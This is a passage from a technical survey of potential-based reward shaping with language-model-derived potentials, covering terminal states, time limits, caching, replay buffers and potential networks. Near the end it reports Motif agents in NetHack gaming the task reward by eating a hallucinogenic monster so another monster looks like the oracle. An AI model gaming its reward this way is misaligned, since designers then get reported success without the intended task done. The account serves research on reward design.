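
His example has two terminal states, each one step from the start. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

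A language model can easily produce such a mistake. Suppose a fatal tile beyond the door ends the episode without a reward. Its caption mentions only the open door, so the tile gets the same score as C. If the program doesn't set the tile's potential to zero, an agent that reaches it in three moves keeps γ³ × 0.756 = 0.65. The goal, also three moves away, is worth 0.90, so it remains the better choice. At the raw score of 3.583, the agent keeps 3.07, so dying on the tile becomes the optimal policy.

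Making the tile's potential small does not replace the rule of setting it to zero. If the goal were ten moves from the start, it would be worth 0.95⁹ = 0.63, and the tile would be worth more even at the scaled value. When the tile's potential is zero, stepping onto it from C gives a reward of −0.756, while stepping to the goal gives 0.244.

Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential isn't enough either, because γᴺ depends on the episode's length. With a potential of −2 at both the goal and the tile, the direct route to the goal would be worth 0.90 − 1.71 = −0.81, leaving aside Φ(s₀), so waiting forever would be better.

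Setting the last shaping term to zero, which Grześ had proposed in his doctoral thesis, does not help either. The sum then stops one step earlier and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so the same problem arises at the state before the end. The program has to compute the last shaping term as usual, with 0 in place of Φ(s′).

When potentials are negative, the rule rewards stepping into any terminal state, even a fatal one, because the step from s earns −Φ(s), which is positive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this on a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava and a single gap. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, and set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance. Halfway to the goal, with straight-line distances, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

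In the first 500,000 training steps, 23 per cent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 29 per cent with shaping based on shortest-path distances and 53 per cent with shaping based on straight-line distances. When the agents could see less of the grid, these figures were 19, 43 and 58 per cent. Agents with shortest-path shaping still learned the task faster than agents without shaping. Early deaths may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real robot they would be a good reason to keep the potential positive. With potentials from 0 to 0.9, a fatal step never earns a positive shaping reward.

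### Time limits

Training programs usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent has reached neither the goal nor a fatal state. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for environments, calls this truncation and reserves the word termination for endings that depend on the state. The right potential at a time limit depends on why the limit exists. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains in detail how time limits differ in their purpose.

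Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts exactly 300 steps. The last state is then terminal and needs a potential of zero. The agent should also observe the remaining time, because the best action may depend on it. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent earns 1 for jumping into a trap and then loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent can't learn this without observing the remaining time.

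More often, the task could continue, and the limit only serves to restart the agent regularly. The learner should then bootstrap, which means adding its estimate of the last state's value to the return. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way with episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

With bootstrapping, the last state keeps its normal potential. In the shaped task, the value of a state is V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is its value in the original task. At a cut-off after T steps, the learner therefore adds

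γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)]

and the part with Φ cancels the γᵀΦ(s_T) left over from the telescoping sum. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice. Suppose the limit strikes just after the agent has opened the door. The correct estimate for that move is 0.208 + 0.95 × 0.244 = 0.44. With a potential of zero at the cut-off, it would be −0.510 + 0.95 × 0.244 = −0.28, and the agent would learn that opening the door is a mistake.

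The literature gives conflicting advice on what the potential should be when an episode ends. Grześ, like Müller and Kudenko in 2025, sets it to zero whenever an episode stops, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep its value if the episode stops at a time limit. Setting it to zero suits a learner that treats the time limit as a real ending, and keeping it suits a learner that bootstraps at that point.

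### The potential as a set of initial values

The scale of the potential also affects how the agent explores, because shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction of its error. Suppose learner 1 receives shaping rewards, while learner 2 receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry of its table. The error of learner 1 is

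r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

r + γ max [Q₁(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s)]

If Q₂ = Q₁ + Φ, the two learners have the same error. The equation holds at the start, and it continues to hold because equal errors change both tables by the same amount. Within a state, the two tables differ by the same number for every action, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates, such as usually taking the best one, behaves identically for both learners. When the estimates are stored in a table, the designer can start them at Φ instead of adding shaping rewards.

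The equivalence gives another reason for the terminal-state rule. No reward follows a terminal state, so its value starts at zero, and its potential must be zero too.

Wiewiora also warns that when the agent has to reach a goal, initial values below the true values can make the time needed to find it grow exponentially with the size of the task. In deterministic environments, initial values above the true values avoid this, because every untried action looks promising. The scaled potentials of 0.114, 0.510 and 0.756 are all below the optimal values of 0.9025, 0.95 and 1. Raising all three above the optimal values would break the rule that the potential should stay below the goal reward. The agent therefore has to rely on the order of the potentials to find the goal.

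### Shifting the potential to fit the initial values

Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper asks when a learner can make use of shaping rewards from its first steps. Suppose every estimate starts at the same value Q₀. After a step with total reward R′, Q-learning moves the estimate towards R′ + γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

In the key-and-door task, picking up the key earns 0.371 with the sigmoid potential. If the agent's value estimates start at 0, this reward raises the estimate for picking up the key, and the agent is more likely to do it again. If they start at 10, a reward must exceed 0.5 to raise the estimate, so the agent is less likely to repeat the action. If they start at −1, the threshold is −0.05. Waiting in B earns −0.026, which raises the estimate for waiting, and the agent may settle on it. A constant reward at every step, such as −1, causes a similar mismatch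 between the rewards and the starting estimates.

Rescaling the potential can't repair this, because the potential also has to stay below the goal reward. Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

On an ordinary step, the added constants contribute γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. If the task pays r at every ordinary step, the shift that removes the mismatch is

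b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

With Q₀ = 10, r = 0 and γ = 0.95, b is 0.5, and every potential falls by 10. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent now starts from 10 + (Φ − 10) = Φ, as if its table had started at zero.

Tests of the formula on a grid where only the goal gave a reward used initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each estimate, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, again only the matching shift helped, but some runs converged quickly and others did not converge.

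The failures came from the potential used at the end of the episode. For estimates that start at zero, the matching shift lowers every potential by 20, so an agent gets an extra 20 for entering any state whose potential is zero. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at time limits, and some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had been cut off. Bootstrapping at time limits and keeping the state's potential, instead of setting it to zero, would remove this extra reward there, but an agent would still get it for entering a fatal state.

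Two further tests used deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. In Mountain Car, a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill and receives a reward of −1 per step. The formula gives a shift of about 1 for this task. The agent solved it reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, and the formula gives a shift of about −1. The agent learned faster than without shaping at every tested shift of zero or below, and failed at every positive one.

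Khabibullaev and Dandekar found no such benefit with PPO. They used a grid with a wall and gave the agent a narrow view. In 3 of 10 runs with a shortest-path potential, the agent went round in loops and never learned the task. This potential was negative, so the agent received a small reward for standing still. Raising the potential by 1 turned that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, whereas the agent learned the task in all 10 runs without shaping. The cause of the loops remains unknown. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing value estimates, so the argument about first updates may not apply to it.

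If a task rewards the agent only at the goal and the estimates start near zero, the formula gives a shift of about zero, so potentials between 0 and 0.9 need no further adjustment.

### Optimistic potentials and noisy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly, making an action more or less likely in proportion to the return G that followed it. With shaping and a terminal potential of zero, the return from state s becomes G − Φ(s). *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that this does not change the average update. Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, and the action probabilities always sum to 1, so its effects cancel on average.

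Shaping can raise or lower the variance of the updates. Gupta and colleagues show that, in a one-step episode, the variance rises if the potential is positive and more than twice the reward of every action. For example, with a reward of 0.3 and a potential of 0.7, the update is proportional to −0.4 instead of 0.3.

Suppose an agent in C either reaches the goal immediately and gets a return of 1, or fails and gets 0. The table shows the average of (G − Φ)², which determines the variance if the updates are otherwise alike.

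| Success rate from C | No shaping | Φ(C) = 0.756 | Φ(C) = 3.583 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.10 | 0.52 | 12.2 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.11 | 7.3 |

The scaled potential makes the updates noisier while the agent performs poorly and steadier once it performs well, whereas the raw score makes them much noisier throughout. Gupta and colleagues note that even the optimal values, which are the ideal potential in theory, can raise the variance early in training because they overestimate what the agent will achieve at that stage.

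PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and subtracts its prediction from the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has learned V(s) − Φ(s) exactly, the potential no longer affects the updates. Until then, a large potential adds noise. The critic may never learn the potential accurately if it depends on something the agent can't observe.

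## Keeping the potential fixed with caches and controlled updates

The scaled potentials of the key-and-door task are 0.114 for A (no key), 0.510 for B (key held) and 0.756 for C (door open). They preserve the optimal policy only if a state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered it. A program that stores each potential once meets this condition. If a program keeps querying the language model during training, whether it meets the condition depends on when it makes the queries.

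### Three ways to look up a potential

Suppose an episode takes three steps, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to a terminal state whose potential is zero. If the program stores one score per state, the shaping terms telescope to −Φ(s₀).

Suppose instead that the program queries the model each time the agent arrives in a state and keeps the answer until the agent leaves. If uₜ is the answer on arrival at step t, the discounted sum is

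[γu₁ − u₀] + γ[γu₂ − u₁] + γ²[0 − u₂] = −u₀

The model can score the same state differently on each visit, but the score from any one visit still cancels. If an agent waits in A and the model returns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the shaping terms are 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.085 and 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.205. The second term subtracts the 0.3 that raised the first, which cancels the agent's gain from the high score.

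If the program instead queries the model again when the agent leaves a state, the new answer vₜ may differ from the earlier answer uₜ, and the difference at each state along the way adds an error to the return. In a task where reaching the goal earns 1, with γ = 0.95 and independent errors of standard deviation 0.1 in the answers, these differences and the error in v₀ together give the return of a long episode a standard deviation of 0.44.

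| | Sum of the shaping terms | Noise in the return of a long episode |
|---|---|---|
| One stored score per state | −Φ(s₀) | none |
| One query per visit, kept until departure | −u₀ | 0.10, whatever the agent does |
| Separate queries on arrival and departure | −v₀, plus an error from every later state | 0.44 |

Independent errors with mean zero average out, but it takes about 80 episodes to bring a noise of 0.44 down to 0.05.

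Querying once per visit still makes each shaping term noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Storing the score removes this noise too, but makes the error in the stored answer permanent, so the designer should combine several answers before storing the result.

### A potential that never settles

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potential may change throughout training if the shaping term has the form

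γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Querying once per visit is a special case. The return changes by −Φ(s₀, t₀), and in any state the values of all actions shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

They tested this with potentials that carried no information, in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a state, the program gave that state a random potential between 0 and 50. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping. The same was true with a potential that tended to be higher further from the goal. A language model's scores are far less noisy than these random potentials, so their variation from visit to visit is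 unlikely to prevent learning.

The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-agent coordination game, agents without shaping learned the best joint policy less than 10 per cent of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often because the noise changed how they explored.

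Wiewiora's equivalence with initial values doesn't extend to a changing potential, because, as Devlin and Kudenko show, no initial table can anticipate later changes.

### What identifies an entry

A cache looks up each stored score by a key, a piece of text that identifies the question. The key should include everything that could change the answer: the caption, the task, the rest of the prompt, the model's exact version and the temperature.

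The task matters because the caption "The agent holds the key" should get a middling score if the task is to reach the goal square, but a score near 1 if the task is only to fetch the key. The model version matters because a provider may update a model without changing its name. If half the entries come from the old model and half from the new one, the potential is still a fixed function, but differences in potential between states partly reflect differences between the models.

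The same state should always produce exactly the same caption, so the captioning program should list facts in a fixed order and round any measurements. Otherwise "key held, door locked" and "door locked, key held" become two cache entries with separate scores.

If the prompt asks about a subgoal, the lookup key should include it, and the program must look up the right subgoal. In the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues, the two terms for a state refer to different subgoals when the agent completes a subgoal or when the planner revises its plan, which it does at regular intervals and after repeated failure. Suppose an agent in B scores 0.5 for "open the door", and a revised plan replaces this with "walk to the door", for which the same state scores 0.9. The agent then loses 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 just because the plan changed. To prevent this, the program can update the subgoal from g to g′ before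 computing γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), which telescopes over pairs of state and subgoal.

Storing the model's raw answers separately from the finished potentials lets the designer change the scaling without new queries. This separation is especially useful for pairwise rankings, because adding a new state to a Bradley–Terry fit usually shifts the scores of all the others. The program can avoid this by keeping the existing scores fixed and fitting only the new one, or it can refit everything and treat the result as a new version of the potential.

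### Filling the cache in advance or during training

If there are only a few dozen abstract states, the designer can fill the whole cache before training and read through the scores. This is the safest option because every state has its final score before the agent visits it.

If nobody can list the captions beforehand, the program has to add them to the cache as the agent encounters them. The simplest way is to pause the environment until the model has answered. When many copies of the environment run in parallel, two may produce the same new caption at once and get different answers, so the program should keep only the first answer.

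Pausing isn't practical when the environment runs much faster than the language model. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with a system called ONI, introduced in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. They trained agents on NetHack, which describes events in short messages such as "You kill the goblin!", and used these messages as captions. Their program ran 480 copies of the game at about 30,000 steps per second in total.

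For each message, the program looks up the exact text in a hash table. If the message is missing, the program adds it to a queue and the game continues without waiting for a label. A separate machine running Llama 3.1 8B takes the newest message from the queue, judges it and sends the label back to the table. This asynchronous server can label only a tiny share of the observations, often 0.04 per cent or less, but the system keeps 80 to 95 per cent of the speed it would have without a language model.

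Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the answers into rewards:

- Retrieval: the model labels each message as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the agent gets the stored label, or 0 if there is none yet.
- Classification: a small network learns to predict these labels, so it can also judge messages that the language model hasn't seen.
- Ranking: the model compares pairs of messages, and a network learns scores from its answers through a Bradley–Terry model.

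They tested all three versions of ONI on one task with frequent rewards and three with sparse rewards, with five runs each. Agents without the language model failed completely on the sparse tasks, while all three versions did much better. Classification was modestly but consistently better than retrieval, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification. On all but one task, classification also matched Motif, an earlier system that learns from rankings of previously collected observations. Motif needed a billion extra game steps, guided by the game's score, to collect those observations.

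The simple table did well because the same messages recur constantly in the early game, but it depends on having most of them labelled. With only 1 per cent of the labels, retrieval became much worse, while classification performed about as well as before. Running the language model on four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but no clear improvement.

In another test, the ranking agent failed to learn when the program drew pairs evenly from a list of distinct messages. It did learn when the list included repeats, so that common messages came up more often. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the even draw left too few comparisons for the most common messages, especially the blank one. For a potential built from cached rankings, this suggests making more queries about the states the agent visits most.

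ONI's rewards are raw bonuses. To limit repetition, the program divides each message's bonus by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. Repeating a message forever then earns a total of at most 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … ≈ 1.2 times the first bonus. This cap doesn't guarantee policy invariance.

A designer who wants to use ONI's labels as potentials also has to change the captions. "You kill the goblin!" describes an event, and the next message is often blank. If the first message has a potential of 1 and the blank one has a potential of 0, then with γ = 0.95 the agent gains 0.95 when the message appears and loses 1 on the next step. A potential needs captions that describe lasting progress, such as the agent's experience level or how deep it is in the dungeon.

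### Scores that arrive too late

ONI returns 0 for a missing entry. This is harmless with raw bonuses, since the agent only misses a bonus, but with a potential it can subtract reward the agent never received.

Suppose an agent moves from A to B before the model has scored B. The program uses 0 for B, so the shaping term is −0.114. The model then returns a score of 0.510 while the agent is still in B. When the agent opens the door, the program subtracts 0.510, although it added nothing for B when the agent arrived. The table shows the shaping terms for the direct route with this fault and with two ways of avoiding it.

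| Potential of B | Pick up the key | Open the door | Reach the goal | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.510 throughout | 0.371 | 0.208 | −0.756 | −0.114 |
| 0 on arrival, 0.510 on departure | −0.114 | 0.208 | −0.756 | −0.598 |
| 0 for the whole visit | −0.114 | 0.718 | −0.756 | −0.114 |
| A's potential for the whole visit | −0.006 | 0.604 | −0.756 | −0.114 |

The agent loses 0.95 × 0.510 = 0.48 from its return when it first discovers a new stage of the task, which is when guidance matters most. Once every caption has a score, the fault disappears, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal in the long run. But if the learner stores its experience, it may replay the faulty reward many times.

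A state that always has potential 0 is compatible with the theorem, but changing the potential during a visit breaks the sum. The program should therefore keep the potential it used on arrival until the agent leaves, and use the new score only from the next visit. Devlin and Kudenko's proof covers this. Zero is still a poor placeholder because it penalises the agent for entering any new state. Reusing the previous state's potential is better, since the program then treats the new state as part of the same group until it has a score. Terminal states are the exception and always get 0.

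A short test detects this fault and most others that leave extra shaping reward in an episode's total. The program adds up the discounted shaping terms of each episode and compares the sum with γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), using the potentials that applied when the agent arrived in those states. Any difference larger than rounding error means that some state had a different potential when the agent left it than when the agent arrived.

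### Reusing the scores of similar states

Exact lookup fails if captions rarely repeat. *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a program that converts each state into an embedding and reuses a stored answer if the embeddings are similar enough. During training, the program tunes the cache size, the similarity threshold and how often it refreshes old entries.

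On four text-based tasks, the program found a usable cache entry 78 to 82 per cent of the time. It needed about a quarter of the usual queries and kept 96 to 98 per cent of the performance. In a separate test on recorded household tasks, a cache with fixed settings scored 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the tuned cache and 0.61 without a cache.

These results may not carry over to potentials, because Shihab and colleagues store the model's suggested actions. A slightly wrong suggestion matters little if the agent's own value estimates can correct it. Potentials depend on progress, which can differ sharply between similar captions. For example, "The agent holds the key and the door is locked" differs by one word from the caption for an open door, so their embeddings may be very close. The designer should check that states with clearly different progress never share a cache entry.

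Refreshing entries or discarding old ones is also risky, because a state's score can then change while the agent is in that state. Even if the program does neither, a state's nearest stored match can change when the program adds a closer one. To prevent this, the program can copy the matched score into a new entry under the state's own caption when that state first appears, and use only that entry from then on.

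### Switching to a new version

Sometimes the designer has good reason to change the potential, such as a wrong score or a better language model. Systems that learn the potential with a network often retrain it as the agent explores. In both cases, the program should number and freeze each version of the potential, and switch versions at planned times.

The end of an episode is the best time to switch potentials. For example, if the designer replaces the sigmoid potentials with the rank-based ones (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) while an agent is in B, and the program uses the new value when the agent leaves, the agent loses 0.95 × (0.6 − 0.510) = 0.086. If environments run in parallel, each copy can finish its current episode with the old version.

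Even a clean switch disturbs what the agent has learned. Wiewiora's equivalence gives the exact effect for a learner with a value table. With potential Φ₁ and table Q, the agent behaves like an unshaped learner whose table is Q + Φ₁, and after the switch to Φ₂ it behaves like one whose table is Q + Φ₂. The switch is therefore equivalent to adding Φ₂(s) − Φ₁(s) to all of an unshaped learner's value estimates in each state s. In this example, that adds 0.186 in A, 0.090 in B and 0.144 in C.

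These additions give the agent new guidance early in training, but late in training, when the estimates are nearly right, the additions are errors that it has to unlearn. Adjusting the table by Φ₁ − Φ₂ would remove the disturbance, but the agent would then behave as if the switch had never happened. This is a good reason to make large changes to the potential early and to stop updating it once the agent reaches the goal regularly.

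### What the guarantee means for a changing potential

Bahrpeyma finds that when the potential changes, the meaning of policy invariance depends on what causes the changes. The table gives the main cases, with examples from language-model potentials.

| The potential depends on | Invariance holds for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule | The original task with a clock added to the state | The designer replaces the table after 100,000 steps |
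| A summary that the program updates step by step | The original task with the summary added to the state | A cache that fills up as the agent meets new captions |
| The learner's networks, policy or stored experience | A much larger process that includes the learner itself | A network that the program retrains on images from the agent's own exploration |
| The full history, with no adequate summary | Decisions based on whole histories | A model that rereads the entire training record before each score |

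According to Bahrpeyma, usually only the first two cases give a guarantee about the original task that a designer can check. In the third case, the larger process is enormous and specific to one learner, and it may not behave like a fixed task.

The shaping terms cancel in all four cases, provided the program uses the potential computed on arrival at a state for both terms involving that state. The episode's return then changes only by the potential of the starting state, which the program sets before the agent acts. In the lower rows, however, the shaped task changes over time, while standard proofs of convergence require a fixed task. The practical risk is unstable learning, and limiting the number of updates reduces it.

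The guarantee requires another step if the model scores actions as well as states. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the potential then shifts the value of each action by a different amount, so the agent has to correct for the shift when it chooses an action. Scoring only states makes this correction unnecessary. Bahrpeyma credits the same line of work with showing that an earlier method, which learned its potential from advice during training, could change the optimal policy.

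### Recomputing stored rewards

Many learners keep a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly. When the potential changes, the shaping rewards in the buffer become out of date.

This problem first appeared in systems that learn a reward from preferences. *PEBBLE* (2021) recomputes the rewards of all stored transitions whenever its reward model changes, and reports that this stabilises learning and improves results considerably. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated walking robot did worse when some of the stored data kept its initial reward of zero. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which learns rewards from a language model's preferences, also recomputes all stored rewards after each update.

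In these systems, the stored reward comes directly from the reward model. A shaping reward contains two potentials, and the program must recompute both with the same version. The next table shows what happens if the program updates only the arrival term when switching from sigmoid to rank-based potentials. The last step includes the goal reward of 1.

| | Both terms old | Both terms new | Arrival new, departure old |
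|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in A for one step | −0.006 | −0.015 | 0.171 |
| Pick up the key | 0.371 | 0.270 | 0.456 |
| Open the door | 0.208 | 0.255 | 0.345 |
| Reach the goal | 0.244 | 0.100 | 0.244 |
| Return of the direct route | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Return of waiting in A for ever | −0.11 | −0.30 | 3.42 |

With matching versions, the direct route beats waiting by 0.9025, as it does without shaping. With mixed versions, waiting in A earns 0.171 at every step, and a learner trained on these rewards would learn never to pick up the key.

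Leaving all the old rewards in place is less harmful, because each one is internally consistent. But the buffer then contains rewards from several versions of the potential. If most transitions into B are old and most transitions out of B are new, the old and new potentials of B don't cancel when the learner combines them.

Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards each time they retrain their potential, and cite the 2012 theorem as justification. Bahrpeyma objects that their description leaves unclear whether they update both terms. If they update only the arrival term, the guarantee fails. If they update both, the 1999 theorem applies to each version of the potential separately, and the learner faces a series of differently shaped tasks, each with the same optimal policies as the original. The second reading seems more natural, since they describe recomputing the shaped rewards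 as a whole. Neither theorem covers how well a learner copes with moving from one task to the next.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes three things a designer might want from a replay buffer: potentials paired as the 2012 theorem requires, rewards that match what the agent received at the time, and a fixed learning target. Storing the original potentials of both states with each transition achieves the first two but not the third. Recomputing everything loses the historical rewards, and the target still changes at the next update. Freezing the potential for long periods and emptying the buffer at each switch comes close to achieving all three, but discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options.

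When the potential changes only a few times, recomputing the shaping reward is most practical. The program can store the task's own reward and the captions of both states, then compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the current table whenever it samples a transition, so both terms always come from the same version of the potential. Recomputing also corrects transitions that the program recorded before a state had a score.

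Two other parts of the learner can retain an old version of the potential. Many learners use a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that estimates the value of the next state. Right after a switch, its estimates still reflect the old potential, so the program should update the target network soon afterwards. Learners that add up rewards over several steps before using an estimate also have to use one version of the potential for all of those steps.

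PPO and similar methods avoid the replay problem because they discard each batch of experience after using it. Their critic still has to relearn V(s) − Φ(s) whenever the potential changes, so they also benefit from infrequent updates to Φ.

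## Training a network to stand in for the language model

A cache works well when the same captions repeat often, but in some tasks the states hardly ever repeat. The robot simulators that Müller and Kudenko used describe each state with 18 or 59 numbers. Even with each of 18 numbers rounded to one of ten levels, the cache could need 10¹⁸ entries. Camera images almost never repeat exactly. For such tasks, the designer can train a small neural network on the language model's answers for a few thousand states and use its output as the potential for all the others. For a few dozen abstract states, a table is better because the designer can read and correct every entry.

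### Building a potential network

The program first collects states for the language model to judge. These should include states from failed episodes and aimless exploration, because an untrained agent spends most of its time there. The language model then ranks the states in pairs or scores them one by one. Only this training set needs captions, because the trained network can work directly from the environment's numbers or images.

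Training on pairs minimises the cross-entropy loss of the Bradley–Terry model, as in the earlier work of Lin and colleagues. Training on scores, called regression, minimises the average of (f(s) − y)², where f(s) is the network's output for state s and y is the language model's score.

Regression can fail when most scores are the same. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on seven simulated control and robot tasks, using images and a vision-language model. Networks trained on pairs led to better policies on all seven. For opening a drawer, the network trained on scores output zero throughout a successful episode, probably because the model had scored most images 0. If 95 of 100 images score 0 and the other five score 0.6, a network that outputs 0.03 for every image has a mean squared error of only 0.017, so learning to tell the images apart would reduce the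 error very little. Drawing training images evenly from low and high scores would reduce this problem. However, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's feedback was more effective as absolute ratings than as comparisons of pairs.

The program should hold out about a fifth of the data for testing and keep each episode entirely in the training set or the test set. Neighbouring states in an episode look nearly alike, so splitting them between the two sets would make the test too easy. Accuracy on the language model's labels measures only how well the network imitates the model. To check whether the potential is right, the designer needs some pairs whose correct order is known. With 200 such pairs, a measured accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points.

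Once the network passes its tests, the program freezes its weights. If the network contains dropout or batch normalisation layers, the program also has to put them into evaluation mode to keep the potential fixed. During training, dropout switches off random parts of the network, and batch normalisation makes the output for one state depend on the other states in the batch. The program then computes Φ(s) = 0.9σ(f(s)), sets the potential of terminal states to zero and adds the shaping term to the reward. If the network continues to learn while the agent trains, the program also has to recompute stored rewards, because updating the network changes the potential.

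### From PixL2R to Motif

Researchers used such networks as potentials before large language models were available to label the data. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) trained a network to judge whether a video of a robot matched a written description, such as "Push the green button". The training data came from 13 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and included 520 descriptions written by people.

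Because the network would have to judge unfinished attempts, they also trained it on partial videos. When the network saw the first l of a video's L frames, the target was l/L for a matching description and −l/L for a wrong one. The wrong descriptions usually named another object in the same scene. Otherwise, the network could have scored well just by checking whether the named object was visible. They used the predicted score, which lies between −1 and 1, as the potential.

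They tested it on 16 scenes that agents could learn with a hand-made dense reward, which gives feedback at every step, but struggled to learn with a sparse one. The language-based potential significantly improved learning with either reward. The table shows the average number of successful episodes in 500,000 steps when they added the potential to the dense reward.

| Version of the potential | Successful episodes |
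|---|---|
| None (dense reward only) | 79.4 |
| Regression on partial videos | 126.9 |
| Classification as matching or not | 102.0 |
| Regression, last frame only | 133.5 |
| Regression, frames averaged without their order | 78.4 |
| Regression, one camera instead of three | 100.4 |

Averaging the frames may have failed because an average doesn't show where the robot is now. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it failed because it hid the direction of movement, but this seems less likely, since a single last frame doesn't show the direction either and worked at least as well as the full video. This suggests that a potential based on the current state can be enough for shaping.

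In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) replaced the human descriptions with a language model's preferences. They collected messages from NetHack, the dungeon game later used in ONI, and had Llama 2 70B compare 500,000 pairs. They trained a small network on 80 per cent of the pairs, used the rest for validation and stopped after ten passes through the data, when the validation loss had levelled off. They kept the network fixed while the agent trained.

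Motif uses the network's output as a raw bonus. It sets scores below the median to zero and reduces the bonus for repeated messages in the same way as ONI. Without this reduction, agents got stuck in loops, trying to interact with objects that their action set didn't let them use. With the reduction, an agent trained only on Motif's bonus scored higher in the game than one trained on the game score itself.

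Potential-based shaping would not remove the risk that agents exploit a flaw in the task's own reward. In a task to find a character called the oracle, agents trained on the task reward plus Motif's bonus succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but they almost never left the first level of the dungeon. They had learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another monster looked like the oracle, which the environment counted as success. With a reworded prompt, the agents learned to go down and look for the real oracle. Policy invariance protects a task only from errors in the added reward, and this behaviour earned the task reward itself, so it would still be a good plan under potential-based shaping.

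*Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* trained a network on a language model's preferences and used it as a potential. The language model compared captions of five-step stretches of play without being told the goal, so its answers reflected what is generally useful in the environment, and one network could serve many tasks. In grid worlds where the agent had to find a given object, the potential sped up learning even when the target was a key or a purple object, although the training data contained no tasks with those targets. It also helped when the preferences came from Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Data from a random policy were enough for the grid tasks but less suited to the survival game Crafter, where random play may seldom reach the situations needed to make a wooden pickaxe. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) likewise uses a trained progress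 model as the potential for robot tasks.

### VLM-PBRS: learning the potential from images

Müller and Kudenko's system, VLM-PBRS, trains the potential and the agent together. It builds on RL-VLM-F, which also has a vision-language model compare images, but pays the trained network's output directly as the reward. VLM-PBRS works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance while the program saves camera images.
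2. The program draws 20 random pairs of saved images. For each pair, the vision-language model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with regard to the goal. It then names the better image or states that there is no difference.
3. The program trains a network on all the labels so far, leaving out pairs without a preference.
4. It computes the potential as 0.9σ(f(s)), with zero for terminal states, and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer.
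5. The agent trains for another 4,000 steps with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and the program returns to step 2.

This comes to about 5,000 labels over a million steps. Only the potential network uses the images, while the agent's policy uses the simulator's numbers.

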